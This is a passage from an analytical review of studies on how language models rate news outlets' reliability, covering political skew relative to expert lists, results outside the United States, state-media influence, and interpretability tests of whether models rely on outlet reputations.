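Wenzel Neves and colleagues found that models spread their ratings more widely than MBFC does, but it is less clear that this stretching explains the gap on the 2,683 outlets. In a simple linear regression, the amount of stretching equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the language model's spread to the experts' spread. GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts on the outlets that all nine models rated, so to stretch the scale by a factor of 1.3, its ratings would need to be about 2.4 times as spread out as the experts' ratings. If the expert list has a reliability of only 0.70, which would lower the correlation,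 GPT-4o's ratings would still need to be about 1.7 times as spread out.

A model's ratings could also span a narrower range than the experts' ratings, which would have the opposite effect. If the model's rating were 0.7 times the expert rating plus 0.2, an outlet that experts rate at 0.8 would lose 0.04 and one they rate at 0.4 would gain 0.08. The average gap would then favour right-leaning outlets, and could hide a real left-leaning bias in the model.

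Comparing outlets with equal expert ratings can also mislead, because expert ratings contain errors. Suppose that the true reliability of left-leaning outlets averages 0.8 and that of right-leaning ones 0.6, and that 70% of the variation in expert ratings within each side reflects real differences in reliability. For an outlet that experts rate 0.7, the best estimate of true reliability is then 70% of that rating plus 30% of its side's average, which is 0.73 for a left-leaning outlet and 0.67 for a right-leaning one. A perfectly accurate model would on average rate the right-leaning outlet 0.06 lower, even though the experts gave both the same score.

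The average rating gap avoids this problem because random errors in the expert ratings cancel out over many outlets. Using both methods on the same data is therefore worthwhile. If both suggested that the models favoured the left, neither stretching nor random error alone could easily explain the result. Yang and Menczer have published their data, so other researchers could do this without collecting new ratings from the models.

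The existing results count most clearly against the idea that models only copy the experts. If they did, the average gap would be zero on both sides, but seven models had gaps that favoured the left. Copying could still explain these gaps if the models learned from other sources that lean further left than the aggregate list. Critics also accuse the expert lists of political bias, but models that merely copied that bias would show no gap.

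The effect of the Independent role is some evidence that the models do lean left. If stretching caused the whole gap, telling a model that it is an Independent should make little difference. But with that instruction, the number of models with a significant gap fell from seven to four. This isn't conclusive, because the instruction might also change how widely a model spreads its ratings.

### Are right-leaning outlets less accurate?

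If right-leaning outlets in these samples are less accurate on average, a fair rater should give them lower average ratings. Expert lists can't settle whether they are less accurate for someone who suspects the experts of political bias, but other evidence also suggests that they are.

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, analyzed Community Notes, the system in which users of X add corrections to posts. A diverse group of users, not professional fact-checkers, must agree that a post is misleading. Users flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats. Republicans weren't meaningfully overrepresented on X, so the difference isn't explained by there being more of them.

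An earlier study in *Nature* by Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues looked at which news sites people shared. Reason, an American magazine, reports that the researchers judged the sites partly by trust ratings from a politically balanced sample of 970 Republicans and Democrats. By this measure too, right-leaning users shared more links to low-quality sites. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study, *social media users actions rather than biased policies could drive differences*, concludes that a platform could suspend more conservatives without a biased policy. By the same reasoning, models could rate right-leaning outlets lower on average without being biased against them.

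Republicans in the YouGov survey tended to trust outlets more when MBFC rated them lower. This can be consistent with the *Nature* study's result, because that study averaged the views of both parties and the survey covered 27 famous outlets, about which the parties disagree sharply. People in both parties may also distrust an obscure hoax site even if they disagree about CNN and Fox News.

Both studies measured what people share, not the average accuracy of left-leaning or right-leaning outlets. A few popular, unreliable sites could account for much of the sharing. The evidence makes it plausible that right-leaning outlets deserve lower ratings on average, but it doesn't justify marking down an accurate right-leaning outlet. It also doesn't explain why models rate right-leaning outlets lower relative to expert ratings, unless the experts are too generous to those outlets.

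### When trustworthiness or content is the same

Peterson (2024), in *What does AI consider praiseworthy?*, tested political leaning and trustworthiness together. He told six models about plans to support or oppose a news source, such as promoting it on social media, rather than asking them for ratings. He scored each reply as praise, neutral or criticism, reversing the score for plans to oppose the source. For each model, he estimated how the replies depended on the source's leaning and trustworthiness, using scores from Ad Fontes Media.

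Before any adjustment, praise scores were lower for right-leaning sources. But sources far from the centre on either side had much lower trustworthiness scores, and slightly more of these extreme sources were on the right. After Peterson adjusted for trustworthiness and extremity, three models (Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral 8x22B) showed no significant effect of leaning. Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3 70B and Qwen 1.5 32B still responded less favourably to right-leaning sources.

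The size of these remaining effects, which Peterson calls small, depends on how far apart the compared sources are. The Ad Fontes scores in his data run from −28 on the left to 44 on the right. For Qwen, with trustworthiness held constant, each point to the right lowered the log odds of a more favourable reply by 0.013. Moving a source from −20 to +20 would therefore multiply the odds by e^(−0.52), or about 0.59, a drop of roughly 40%. The same move would lower the odds by about 30% for Llama and 21% for Gemini.

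When Peterson measured political leaning with AllSides' ratings instead, the effect was no longer significant for Gemini but remained for Llama and Qwen. Random error in the trustworthiness scores could account for some of the remaining effect, as it could when comparing outlets with equal expert ratings. But GPT-3.5 responded to trustworthiness about as strongly as Llama did and showed no effect of leaning, so error in the scores doesn't always produce one. Praising a user's plan is also a different task from rating an outlet, and all six models date from 2024 or earlier.

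Attaching an outlet's name to another outlet's article also isolates the effect of the name. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) did this with stories about 3,855 news events from AllSides. For each event, a model was given one article from the left, one from the centre and one from the right, and had to choose one. The study tested twelve models, including GPT-4.1 Mini, Phi-4 and Qwen 2.5 7B.

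The models' choices were skewed against right-leaning articles even when they couldn't see the outlets' names, and showing the names increased the skew. When Khan and colleagues swapped the names, models still selected right-leaning articles that carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. The names therefore affected most models' choices separately from the text, though the smaller models often had only weak preferences between outlets.

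The swap shows that a right-leaning outlet's name can lead models to judge an article less favourably. Telling the models not to favour any source did little to reduce this skew and sometimes increased it. The swap doesn't show whether the outlet deserves the lower judgement, because the models might be responding to its politics or to its record on accuracy. To separate the two, researchers could repeat the swap using only pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning outlets that several expert lists rate equally.

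## Does the agreement hold outside the United States?

There is much less evidence for other countries. Three models agreed with MBFC about as closely on 20 well-known German outlets as on American ones. In Bangladesh, nine models agreed only moderately with a small survey of people in journalism and media studies. A large test isn't possible yet for many countries because the expert lists cover too few of their outlets.

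### Twenty German outlets

Wenzel Neves and colleagues started with the 40 German outlets in Medienkompass, an online survey of what people think of the media, but MBFC had rated only 20 of them. For those 20, the rank correlation between the model's ratings and MBFC's factual-reporting labels was 0.93 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.92 for GPT-OSS 120B and 0.86 for Mixtral 8x7B. These correlations are higher than the 0.80 to 0.84 for American outlets, but the difference could be chance, because with 20 outlets the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.86 runs from roughly 0.65 to 0.95.

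Llama and GPT-OSS did almost as well as they could have. MBFC rates ten of the outlets High, five Mostly Factual, four Mixed and one Very Low. Because many outlets share a rating, a model that ranked all 20 without ties, in an order consistent with MBFC's ratings, would have a ρ of only about 0.92.

The German outlets are also a better test of whether models recognise good reporting or only political leaning. MBFC rates three right-leaning German outlets High (Handelsblatt, Die Welt and the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung), but none of the right-leaning American ones. A rule that scored right-leaning outlets below all the others would have a correlation of 0.26 with MBFC's factual labels in Germany, compared with 0.69 in the United States. A rule based on distance from the centre, which marked down only the five German outlets that MBFC labels Left, Right or Extreme Right, would reach 0.62.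 All three models have higher correlations than either rule.

The models agreed less with the German public. Medienkompass divides its 1,151 respondents into four groups by political outlook and, separately, into three by attitude to the mainstream media. The table shows how the models' ratings and MBFC's ratings correlate with each group's.

| Group | Mixtral | Llama | GPT-OSS | MBFC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
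| Liberal left | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Conservative left | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Liberal right | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Conservative right | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Mostly agree with mainstream media | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| Critical of mainstream media | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Reject mainstream media | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.36 | −0.08 |

Only seven of the models' 21 correlations are statistically significant, five of them for Mixtral. Llama's ratings agreed slightly more with those of the liberal right than with those of either left-wing group, so the German results don't repeat the clear preference for Democrats' views that the same models showed in the United States.

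The survey's scale probably explains some of the weaker agreement. Respondents rated outlets from "Sensationalist/Clickbait" through "Basic information" to "Complex", and the models used the same labels for this comparison. An accurate broadcaster with short, plain bulletins could reasonably score low on this scale. The questionnaire is also open to anyone online, so its respondents may not represent the German population.

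### Does the language of the prompt matter?

GPT-OSS refused more German prompts than English ones, either because it lacked information about the outlet or for safety reasons. The researchers asked about every outlet in both languages, so the difference comes from the prompts rather than the choice of outlets.

Part of it may be a translation problem. The German prompts call each outlet a *Nachrichtenagentur*, which means a news agency such as Reuters, but hardly any of the 47 outlets in the study are agencies. The word could have confused a model asked to rate Der Spiegel, a news magazine, and might help explain why GPT-OSS was somewhat less accurate on factual reporting in German.

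The correlations with MBFC average the English and German answers, so they don't show how well the models do in German alone. German prompts would probably give similar results for outlets this well known, since language made little difference to accuracy overall.

*Brand-as-Memory* also found little effect of language. It translated the test articles and the question into Spanish and Chinese, and the order of the eight news brands hardly changed (ρ of at least 0.98, which allows at most one pair of adjacent brands to swap places). But all eight are famous English-language brands, such as the BBC and the New York Times, so the test can't show whether a model would rate a Chinese regional newspaper the same way in Chinese and in English.

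### Twenty outlets in Bangladesh

Prama and Islam tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash, on the 20 most popular news outlets in Bangladesh. Each prompt was in English and gave only the outlet's name.

For comparison, the researchers used an online form to collect ratings from 32 people in journalism and media studies who had no ties to the outlets or to any political party. The researchers call them experts, but most were aged 18 to 29, and the researchers also describe them as students in a caption. Respondents rated each outlet from 0 to 1, or −1 if they didn't know it, and the researchers averaged the ratings.

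The average correlation between a model and these respondents was 0.45, and between two models it was 0.72. These averages are close to Yang and Menczer's 0.50 and 0.79, but the Bangladeshi figures are far less certain. With 20 outlets, the 95% confidence interval for a ρ of 0.45 runs from about 0 to 0.75. Prama and Islam report that every correlation is significant at p < 0.001. That can't be right, because a correlation across 20 outlets must be at least about 0.68 to reach that level, and the average with the respondents is only 0.45.

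The benchmark is weak. Many respondents didn't know some of the outlets, and 73% couldn't rate Amardesh and 67% couldn't rate Mzamin. The published percentages are consistent with 30 respondents, which would mean only eight people rated Amardesh. The Financial Express has an average of 1.0 and no "unknown" answers, so practically everyone must have given it the highest score, which seems unlikely for any newspaper. The averages also cover a narrow range, from 0.60 to 1.0, which tends to lower correlations.

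The survey was new, so the models can't have seen its results in training, which is an advantage over MBFC. They may have seen MBFC's reviews of German outlets, and this difference might partly explain the lower agreement in Bangladesh. But the survey is also a noisy benchmark, which could lower agreement even if the models knew the outlets well.

The paper is inconsistent about abstentions. According to its abstract, larger models more often refused to rate outlets, but according to a later passage, smaller ones did. In the charts, only GPT-4 Turbo and the two Llama models with 70 billion parameters appear to have returned −1 for any outlet, which fits the abstract. Prama and Islam also say, without giving a rate, that smaller models made up more information.

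The error rates in the paper are for political labels. Each model had to link an outlet to one of Bangladesh's two major parties, the Awami League or the Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP), or call it independent, so an outlet close to a third party would have had to count as independent. The share of outlets whose label differed from the respondents' majority view ranged from 10% (Gemini 1.5 Flash) to 80% (Llama 3.1 70B). But the respondents called 19 of the 20 outlets independent, so a model that always answered "Independent" would have been wrong only 5% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Flash gave that answer for almost every outlet, and the other models' error rates mostly reflect how often they linked a newspaper to a party.

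Prama and Islam conclude that six of the nine models favoured the Awami League, rating its outlets about 1.5 times as high as the BNP's. But the respondents linked only one outlet to the Awami League and none to the BNP. The comparison therefore seems to depend on the models' own party labels, many of which Prama and Islam count as errors.

### What larger sets of outlets show

Mujahid and colleagues found that their trained classifiers were more accurate on American outlets than on foreign ones. They show this in a chart without giving figures. They say the accuracy differs because GPT-3.5, whose answers they used to train the classifiers, was itself trained on more text about American sources.

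The questions the researchers asked GPT-3.5 could also be responsible. Several were about an outlet's stance on Trump, Biden, gun control or abortion, and the answers would reveal more about a newspaper in Ohio than about one in Kenya. As with low-traffic outlets, a larger share of mixed and low ratings could explain some of the difference.

In their 2023 test, Yang and Menczer found that ChatGPT's ratings correlated with NewsGuard's at 0.51 for English-language outlets, 0.51 for German, 0.53 for French and 0.38 for Italian. The correlation with MBFC's ratings was 0.65 for all non-English outlets together and 0.60 for the whole list. ChatGPT therefore did about as well in most of these languages as in English, though English-language outlets made up 84% of the NewsGuard list and 89% of the MBFC one.

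The German correlation of 0.51 is far below the 0.86 to 0.93 for the 20 well-known German outlets. The two comparisons used different models and expert lists, but the gap resembles the American one, where agreement is also much closer on a few famous outlets than on a long list. A model can draw on a great deal of text about Der Spiegel or the public broadcaster ARD, much of it in English, but its training data may contain almost nothing about a regional paper in Saxony. A correlation of 0.9 on Germany's best-known outlets is therefore a poor guide to agreement on the rest.

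### How few outlets the lists cover

Testing models on smaller outlets requires expert ratings, which are often missing. Hernandes and Corsi (2024), in *Auditing Google's Search Algorithm*, collected Google's news results in Brazil, Britain and the United States and looked up each outlet's political leaning on MBFC. MBFC had rated about 30% of the 3,082 British and American outlets. It had no rating for most of the Brazilian ones, so the researchers left Brazil out of that part of the study.

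When allowed to abstain, GPT-4o labeled the political leaning of only 307 (14%) of the 2,131 British and American outlets that MBFC hadn't rated. If it can't place an outlet politically, it probably can't rate the outlet's accuracy well either. GPT-4o therefore seems to lack information about most of the outlets that experts haven't reviewed.

The gaps affect fewer readers than one would expect from these numbers, because popular outlets appear in more search results. In Britain and the United States, the 41% of outlets that had a label from either source accounted for 72% of the results. No equivalent figure exists for Brazil.

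Language models may also use local outlets less than search engines do. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) compared the two in nine countries and found that every model returned a smaller share of domestic news outlets to local users than the average search engine did.

### An American scale in other countries

MBFC's left–right scale suits American politics best, partly because it draws on issues such as gun rights and voter ID, which divide American parties much more than German ones. A position on health care that counts as left-wing in the United States may be ordinary conservative policy in Germany.

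Outside the United States, the order of outlets seems more reliable than their exact positions. MBFC's bias labels for the 20 German outlets correlated at 0.89 to 0.94 with the seven Medienkompass groups' views of which outlets lean left or right, and at 0.93 to 0.97 with the models' ratings. But these correlations would be the same even if MBFC placed every German outlet one step too far left.

MBFC's credibility label depends partly on where it places the political centre, because it rewards lack of bias. If it placed an accurate, centrist German outlet too far left, the outlet could drop from High credibility to Medium. The German results above use the factual-reporting label, which depends much less on political balance, so MBFC's American scale probably had little effect on them.

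MBFC's deduction for limited press freedom causes a similar problem. An independent newspaper that reports accurately under a repressive government can lose its High rating because of that government. A model that judged the newspaper only on its reporting would then disagree with MBFC.

### State-controlled media

Expert lists can give state-controlled outlets very low scores. NewsGuard, for example, gives the Russian news agency TASS 15 points out of 100. No published study seems to have compared models' ratings of a large set of such outlets with expert scores, but several have examined other effects of state media on models.

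State media supply a large share of the text available in some languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identified 118 million state-media articles in 114 languages in the kind of web data that developers use to train models. These articles made up as much as 17.8% of all web data in Uyghur. If much of the text about an outlet comes from the outlet itself or from other outlets under the same government, a model could rate it too highly.

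*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, published in *Nature* in 2026, reports that models' political answers were more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom. This is only a correlation, and it concerns attitudes to governments rather than to news outlets. NewsGuard (2025) audited ten chatbots in seven languages and found that they were more likely to make false claims in Russian and Chinese than in the other languages.

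The language of a question also affects which outlets models cite. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) tested seven AI systems and found that 16.7% of citations went to state-controlled media when the question was in a country's own language, compared with 6.0% when it was in English. The systems cited Russian state media 5.3 times as often when asked in Russian as when asked in English, and Chinese state media 2.5 times as often when asked in Mandarin. These differences may come from the search results rather than from how reliable the systems consider each outlet. A search in Russian, for example, returns more Russian-language pages, and state-controlled outlets publish many of them.

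## Do models assess outlets or repeat their reputations?

Much of the agreement between models and expert lists seems to come from what the models already associate with an outlet's name. Two models from 2024 matched NewsGuard's verdicts fairly well when given only web addresses, and a 2026 study found signs that two other models store outlets' reputations internally. But models can also use the evidence on a page, and relying on an outlet's reputation isn't always a mistake.

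### Ratings with and without the homepage

Loru and colleagues mainly gave their models homepage text, but they also tested them with only the outlet's web address. Gemini 1.5 Flash had an F1 of 0.78 with the address alone and 0.86 with the homepage text. GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 with the address alone and 0.79 with the homepage text.

Because the sample is split almost evenly between the two labels, a rule that gave every outlet the same label would score an F1 of 0.65 or 0.68, depending on which label is the target. The address alone accounts for a little over half of Gemini's improvement over this rule and more than four-fifths of GPT-4o mini's.

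Both models can therefore reach most of their agreement with NewsGuard without reading anything the outlet has published. It is less clear how they use the homepage when they have it, because two different approaches would produce similar scores. A model might use only the outlet's name. Or it might assess the whole page and usually reach the rating that the name would have suggested, because outlets with bad reputations often have bad homepages.

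Gemini's improvement when given the homepage doesn't prove that it evaluated the text either. A tagline or a line about the publisher can help a model identify the organisation it is rating, and the aldf.com case shows that an address alone can mislead it.

Similar F1 scores can also come from different verdicts. Two sets of verdicts that are each 80% accurate can disagree on up to 40% of outlets. If GPT-4o mini changed many of its verdicts after seeing the homepages, the pages influenced it even though its score barely changed. Counting the changed verdicts would measure that influence better than comparing the two scores.

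A better test would give the models the homepage text with the outlet's name removed. Eldifrawi and colleagues' system works without names, but it depends on web searches and training on MBFC's labels, so it doesn't show how well a model can rate an outlet from the page text and a simple prompt alone.

### The words models give for their verdicts

Loru and colleagues also asked each model for three lists of keywords about every homepage. One list justified the rating, one gave the words from the page that had determined the rating, and one summarised the page. The lists could be any length. The researchers then counted how often each word appeared for outlets the model had rated reliable and for those it had rated unreliable.

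| List | Typical for "reliable" | Typical for "unreliable" |
|---|---|---|
| Words that justify the rating | Terms for neutrality, transparency and factual reporting | "misinformation", "conspiracy", "bias" |
| Determining words from the page | References to editorial standards, "local news" | "trump", "biden", "deep state" |

The summary words were much the same for reliable and unreliable outlets. Loru and colleagues infer that the two groups often cover similar topics and differ more in how they present them.

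They also gave each keyword a political score, the average leaning of the outlets it appeared with, from −1 (left) to +1 (right). A word listed for one centrist, one centre-right and two right-wing outlets would score (0 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.625. Right-leaning words appeared almost exclusively with unreliable outlets, while neutral and left-leaning words were more typical of reliable ones.

This pattern is weaker evidence than it seems, because a word's score depends on the leanings of the outlets it is used for, not on its meaning. Suppose half the outlets a model calls unreliable are right-wing and half are centrist. If the model lists "misinformation" for all of them, the word scores +0.5, although it has no political content. The scores therefore mostly reflect which outlets the models called unreliable, and don't show that right-wing language caused those ratings. The outlets' leanings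 also come from the models' own labels, although these agreed well with NewsGuard's.

It is also doubtful that the keywords reveal the reasons for a verdict. The prompt asks for the rating first, and a language model writes its answer in order, so the keywords can't have influenced the rating. The same internal process could have produced both, but the model could also be listing words that commonly go with the verdict it has just given. "Misinformation", for example, adds little to "unreliable". Loru and colleagues themselves call the keywords "indirect evidence".

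The words from the page are more informative, but unreliable outlets may write more about the "deep state", so even a model that assessed accuracy perfectly could list the same words. Researchers would have to replace a phrase with a neutral one and ask the model again to find out whether the phrase affects its verdict.

The address-only test allows another check, because its prompt seems to have still included the request for words from the page. If the models listed much the same words without seeing the page, those words would reflect the outlet's reputation rather than its text.

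### Fifty people and a team of AI agents

Loru and colleagues compared how models and people reach their verdicts by having both follow the same procedure on Italian-language outlets. For the models, they set up a team of agents, which were copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash with separate tasks and, in some cases, software tools.

1. One agent picked five of six criteria and ranked them by importance, with only the outlet's address to go on.
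2. Another downloaded the homepage, and a third collected up to two articles from it.
3. Five agents each scored the outlet from 1 to 5 on one criterion and wrote an assessment.
4. A final agent read the assessments and called the outlet reliable or unreliable.

The six criteria were factual accuracy, ownership transparency, author accountability, diversity of perspectives, manipulative language and professional writing. The first agent received them in random order, so no criterion could consistently benefit from its position on the list.

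The human participants were 50 native Italian speakers with no training in assessing news, who took part in a laboratory at Sapienza University of Rome. They chose and ranked criteria from the same list, then browsed six outlets each, reading up to two articles per outlet. They scored each outlet on their chosen criteria and answered yes or no to whether it was reliable. A session took 15 to 20 minutes, or about three minutes per outlet. The participants rated 37 outlets, but some sites blocked the agents, so the comparison covers only 27.

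Almost all human and model rankings put factual accuracy first. Gemini consistently put ownership transparency in its top three, while people rarely chose it and often ranked it last. People gave more weight to manipulative language and professional writing, and their rankings varied more than Gemini's.

The agents flagged every outlet that NewsGuard rates unreliable, but they had trouble recognising the reliable ones. The participants' verdicts had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's. Loru and colleagues also compared the agents and the participants directly. The two groups agreed strongly on the outlets that participants considered unreliable, but the agents rejected 77% of the outlets that participants considered reliable.

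Strictness alone could explain both of these last results. If the agents rejected 77% of all outlets, regardless of what people thought of them, they would agree with 77% of people's rejections and contradict 77% of their approvals. A strict rater would also reject most of the outlets on anyone's list of unreliable ones. The comparison therefore shows that the agents were strict but reveals little about how they reached their verdicts.

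The criteria don't show whether models assess outlets or repeat their reputations either. Gemini ranked them before it had read any page, so the ranking shows which criteria it lists as important, not which ones decided the verdict. Loru and colleagues could use the final agent's scores on the five criteria to estimate how much each one affected the verdict, and do the same for the participants.

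### Is it judgement or an imitation of judgement?

Loru and colleagues conclude that models may rely on word associations and statistical patterns from their training rather than reasoning about the content as a person would. They call the result "epistemia", an illusion of knowledge that arises when plausible wording replaces verification.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) generalise this idea in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. A language model chooses each next piece of text according to probabilities learned from other text. They argue that this process doesn't treat true continuations differently from false ones, and that more data and larger models make the probabilities more accurate without changing the process. They also divide human judgement into seven stages, from taking in sensory and social information to weighing values, and argue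 that models lack a real equivalent of any of them. For example, a model has no experience of the world to check a sentence against and no sense of when to withhold an answer.

Quattrociocchi puts the claim more strongly in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*: "Where a human judges, a model correlates." The article describes an experiment in which 50 people and six models rated news sources and justified their ratings, and reports that only the people referred to facts, past events or experience. The published study supports less than that. Its six models rated English-language outlets, while the 50 people rated Italian ones. Only a seventh model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, followed the same procedure as the people. The people were also asked only for scores and a yes or no, not for written reasons that could be compared with the models' explanations.

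Loru and colleagues also attribute the same behaviour, ranking factual accuracy first, to deliberation in people and to learned word associations in Gemini. This may be true, but the rankings can't show it, because they are the same in both cases. The participants' verdicts don't suggest that they deliberated well, and Loru and colleagues themselves say that people often rely on style and intuition. If "epistemia" means trusting surface plausibility over verification, it describes the participants at least as well as it describes Gemini, which gave more weight than they did to who owns the outlet.

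Experts would have been a better comparison group than the participants. NewsGuard's analysts also check ownership, so Gemini was closer to the professionals on this criterion than the participants were. Gemini may simply have learned from its training data that fact-checkers care about ownership. But a trainee analyst also learns this from written guidelines, and the test for both is whether they then find out who owns the site.

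Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, accept the warning that fluent answers can pass for knowledge. But they object that Quattrociocchi and colleagues compare a model in isolation with a person supported by instruments, records, colleagues and institutions, and that this setup produces much of the difference between the two. They argue that human knowledge is reliable largely because other people check it, and that a telescope can contribute to astronomy without understanding what it shows. They would ask which task people have given the model and who checks the result.

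NewsGuard's analysts have editors and publishers to correct them. The Italian participants, who had no such help, did no better than chance. A fair comparison would test NewsGuard's whole procedure against a model with web search, a way to contact publishers and a human editor. No published study of news ratings has done this.

In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2026) objects to inferring what a system can do from how developers trained its underlying model. For example, a model with access to genetics databases scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored 0.44 or less, though all of them worked by predicting text. Lin also distinguishes between information a model stored in training, information in the prompt, and information it can look up. Asking a model to rate an outlet from its web address alone tests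 only stored information, so the result can't show that the model would fail to use a page or a search tool if it had one.

The argument about epistemia therefore contains two claims that need different evidence. The first is that models rate outlets mainly by reputation, which experiments can test. The second is that predicting text can never amount to judgement. Even perfect agreement with NewsGuard would not count against the second claim, because Quattrociocchi and colleagues hold that epistemia persists even when a model's answers are accurate.

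### People use reputations too

Quattrociocchi writes in *Scientific American* that people bring expectations about the source to a questionable headline, including whether the outlet has a history of careful reporting. A model that rates Reuters from its name alone uses much the same kind of information. This is a problem if the task is to assess a particular page, but the expert lists are meant to measure an outlet's record.

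People may depend on cues about the source even more than models do. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people and three models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5) rated the logic of comments on news headlines, and these cues biased people's ratings more than the models'. But University of Zurich researchers found that models also judged identical texts differently when told who had written them, and were strongly biased against Chinese authors (UZH, *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*).

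Results from one model may also not apply to others. Loru and colleagues expected their findings about Gemini 2.0 Flash to generalise because the six models they tested earlier had behaved consistently, but those models differed a good deal in how many reliable outlets they rejected.

More recent models also differ from each other. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, tested whether models wrongly call real entertainment stories fake more often than real hard news. The error rate was 10.1 percentage points higher for entertainment with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 8.8 points higher with GPT-5.2, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no comparable difference. Telling DeepSeek that it was a fact-checker for entertainment news halved its false alarms, but the same instruction had little effect on GPT-5.2. Some models therefore seem to treat a story's genre as a sign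 of unreliability.

### Looking for reputations inside a model

*Brand-as-Memory* examined the internal activity of models that read images as well as text, mostly Qwen2.5-VL-7B, rather than the keywords and criteria a model writes when asked. The researchers made screenshots of six neutral articles, on subjects such as a reservoir and a telescope, and put different outlets' names at the top. They asked Qwen whether each was a credible, trustworthy news source and measured how strongly it favoured "Yes" over "No".

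The measure is in log odds. At 0 the two answers are equally likely, and each additional point multiplies the odds of "Yes" by about 2.7.

| Outlet | Page layout | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | Broadsheet | 6.32 |
| Reuters | Broadsheet | 5.80 |
| The Guardian | Broadsheet | 4.42 |
| BBC | Broadsheet | 3.91 |
| Daily Mail | Tabloid | 1.48 |
| Daily Mirror | Tabloid | 1.06 |
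| The Sun | Tabloid | −0.66 |
| National Enquirer | Tabloid | −4.59 |

The probability of "Yes" relative to "No" was 99.8% with the *New York Times* at the top of the page and 1% with the *National Enquirer*. Ranking the outlets by this probability gave the study's correlation of 0.88 with MBFC, which is very uncertain. Showing an outlet's logo instead of its name gave a similar ranking, with probabilities in a narrower range.

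The better-rated outlets all had the broadsheet layout and the others all had the tabloid layout, so layout may account for part of the gap between the two groups. It can't explain the 6.07-point difference between the *Daily Mail* and the *Enquirer*, which had the same layout and the same articles.

To find where the name affects the answer, the researchers used a technique called activation patching. Qwen processes its input through 28 layers in turn. The researchers recorded its activity at one layer while it read a *Daily Mail* page, copied that activity into the same layer while it read the matching *Enquirer* page, and let the remaining layers finish the job. They copied only the activity at the final position in the text, where the model produces its answer. The effect of each swap is

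transfer = (score after the swap − original *Enquirer* score) / (*Daily Mail* score − original *Enquirer* score)

A transfer of 0 means the swap made no difference, and 1 means the *Enquirer* page scored as if it came from the *Daily Mail*. Transfer stayed near zero through roughly the first 60% of the layers, then jumped to 0.37 at layer 19. Based on the average scores in the table, a transfer of 0.37 would raise the *Enquirer*'s score from −4.59 to about −2.3. By layer 21, the answer had changed from "No" to "Yes". In InternVL3-8B, a model from a different developer, the effect appeared at about the same relative depth.

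The swap is much stronger evidence than the keywords, because changing something inside the model changed the answer. It shows at which layer the outlet's reputation reaches the position that produces the answer, but it doesn't locate the memory itself. Qwen may have retrieved the reputation in earlier layers, while processing the name at the top of the page.

The researchers also broke the model's activity at layer 20 into simpler components, called features. A high-credibility feature was active for the *New York Times*, Reuters and the BBC, and a low-credibility feature was active for the *Enquirer*, the *Sun* and the *Mirror*. Adding the low-credibility feature to a *New York Times* page lowered its score by 3.63, and adding the high-credibility feature to an *Enquirer* page raised its score by 1.62. Neither change would reverse the model's answer for an average page, so these features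 represent only part of an outlet's reputation.

### When the name and the evidence conflict

*Brand-as-Memory* also tested articles whose sourcing conflicted with the outlet's reputation. The researchers wrote two versions of each article with the same facts. One cited named people and public records, while the other used anonymous sources and sensational wording. The poorly sourced version averaged 1.58 under a reputable name, and the well-sourced version averaged −1.00 under a disreputable one. The researchers estimated that the name had about 1.8 times as much effect as the sourcing.

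Qwen could distinguish the two versions: when the researchers asked whether the article cited specific sources, its answers depended strongly on the text and hardly at all on the outlet. They conclude that the model can detect the evidence in an article but gives more weight to the outlet's name when judging credibility.

This is less surprising given their question, though, which was whether the page was a credible *news source*. A person who saw one badly sourced article in the *New York Times* might also answer yes. Even if the question is about the article, it can be right to judge it by the outlet's name. Suppose that 90% of one outlet's articles are accurate and 30% of another's. Suppose also that weak sourcing is twice as common in inaccurate articles as in accurate ones, and that the reverse is true of strong sourcing. A weakly sourced article from the better outlet then has an 82%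 chance of being accurate (odds of 9 to 2), while a strongly sourced one from the worse outlet has only a 46% chance (odds of 6 to 7). A model that judged both articles by their outlets' names would be reasoning correctly.

The study doesn't measure how informative the name and the sourcing are, so it can't show whether Qwen gives the name too much weight. The ratio of 1.8 also depends on the examples, and would probably be lower if the outlets were similar in quality or the articles contained obvious falsehoods.

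The ratio varied widely between models. A value above 1 in this table means the cue affected the credibility score more than the article's sourcing did.

| Model | Outlet's name | Web address | Author's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3.44 | 1.93 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.79 | 1.49 | 0.06 |
| InternVL3-2B | 1.27 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| InternVL3-8B | 1.64 | 1.33 | 0.28 |
| InternVL3-14B | 1.34 | 3.13 | 0.55 |
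| LLaVA-OV-7B | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| SmolVLM-2B | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.36 |

The outlet's name outweighed the sourcing in five of the seven models, its address in four, and the author's name in none. In the InternVL family, the address mattered more in larger models. With only three models this is a weak trend, but it is a reason not to assume that a larger model will rely more on the text.

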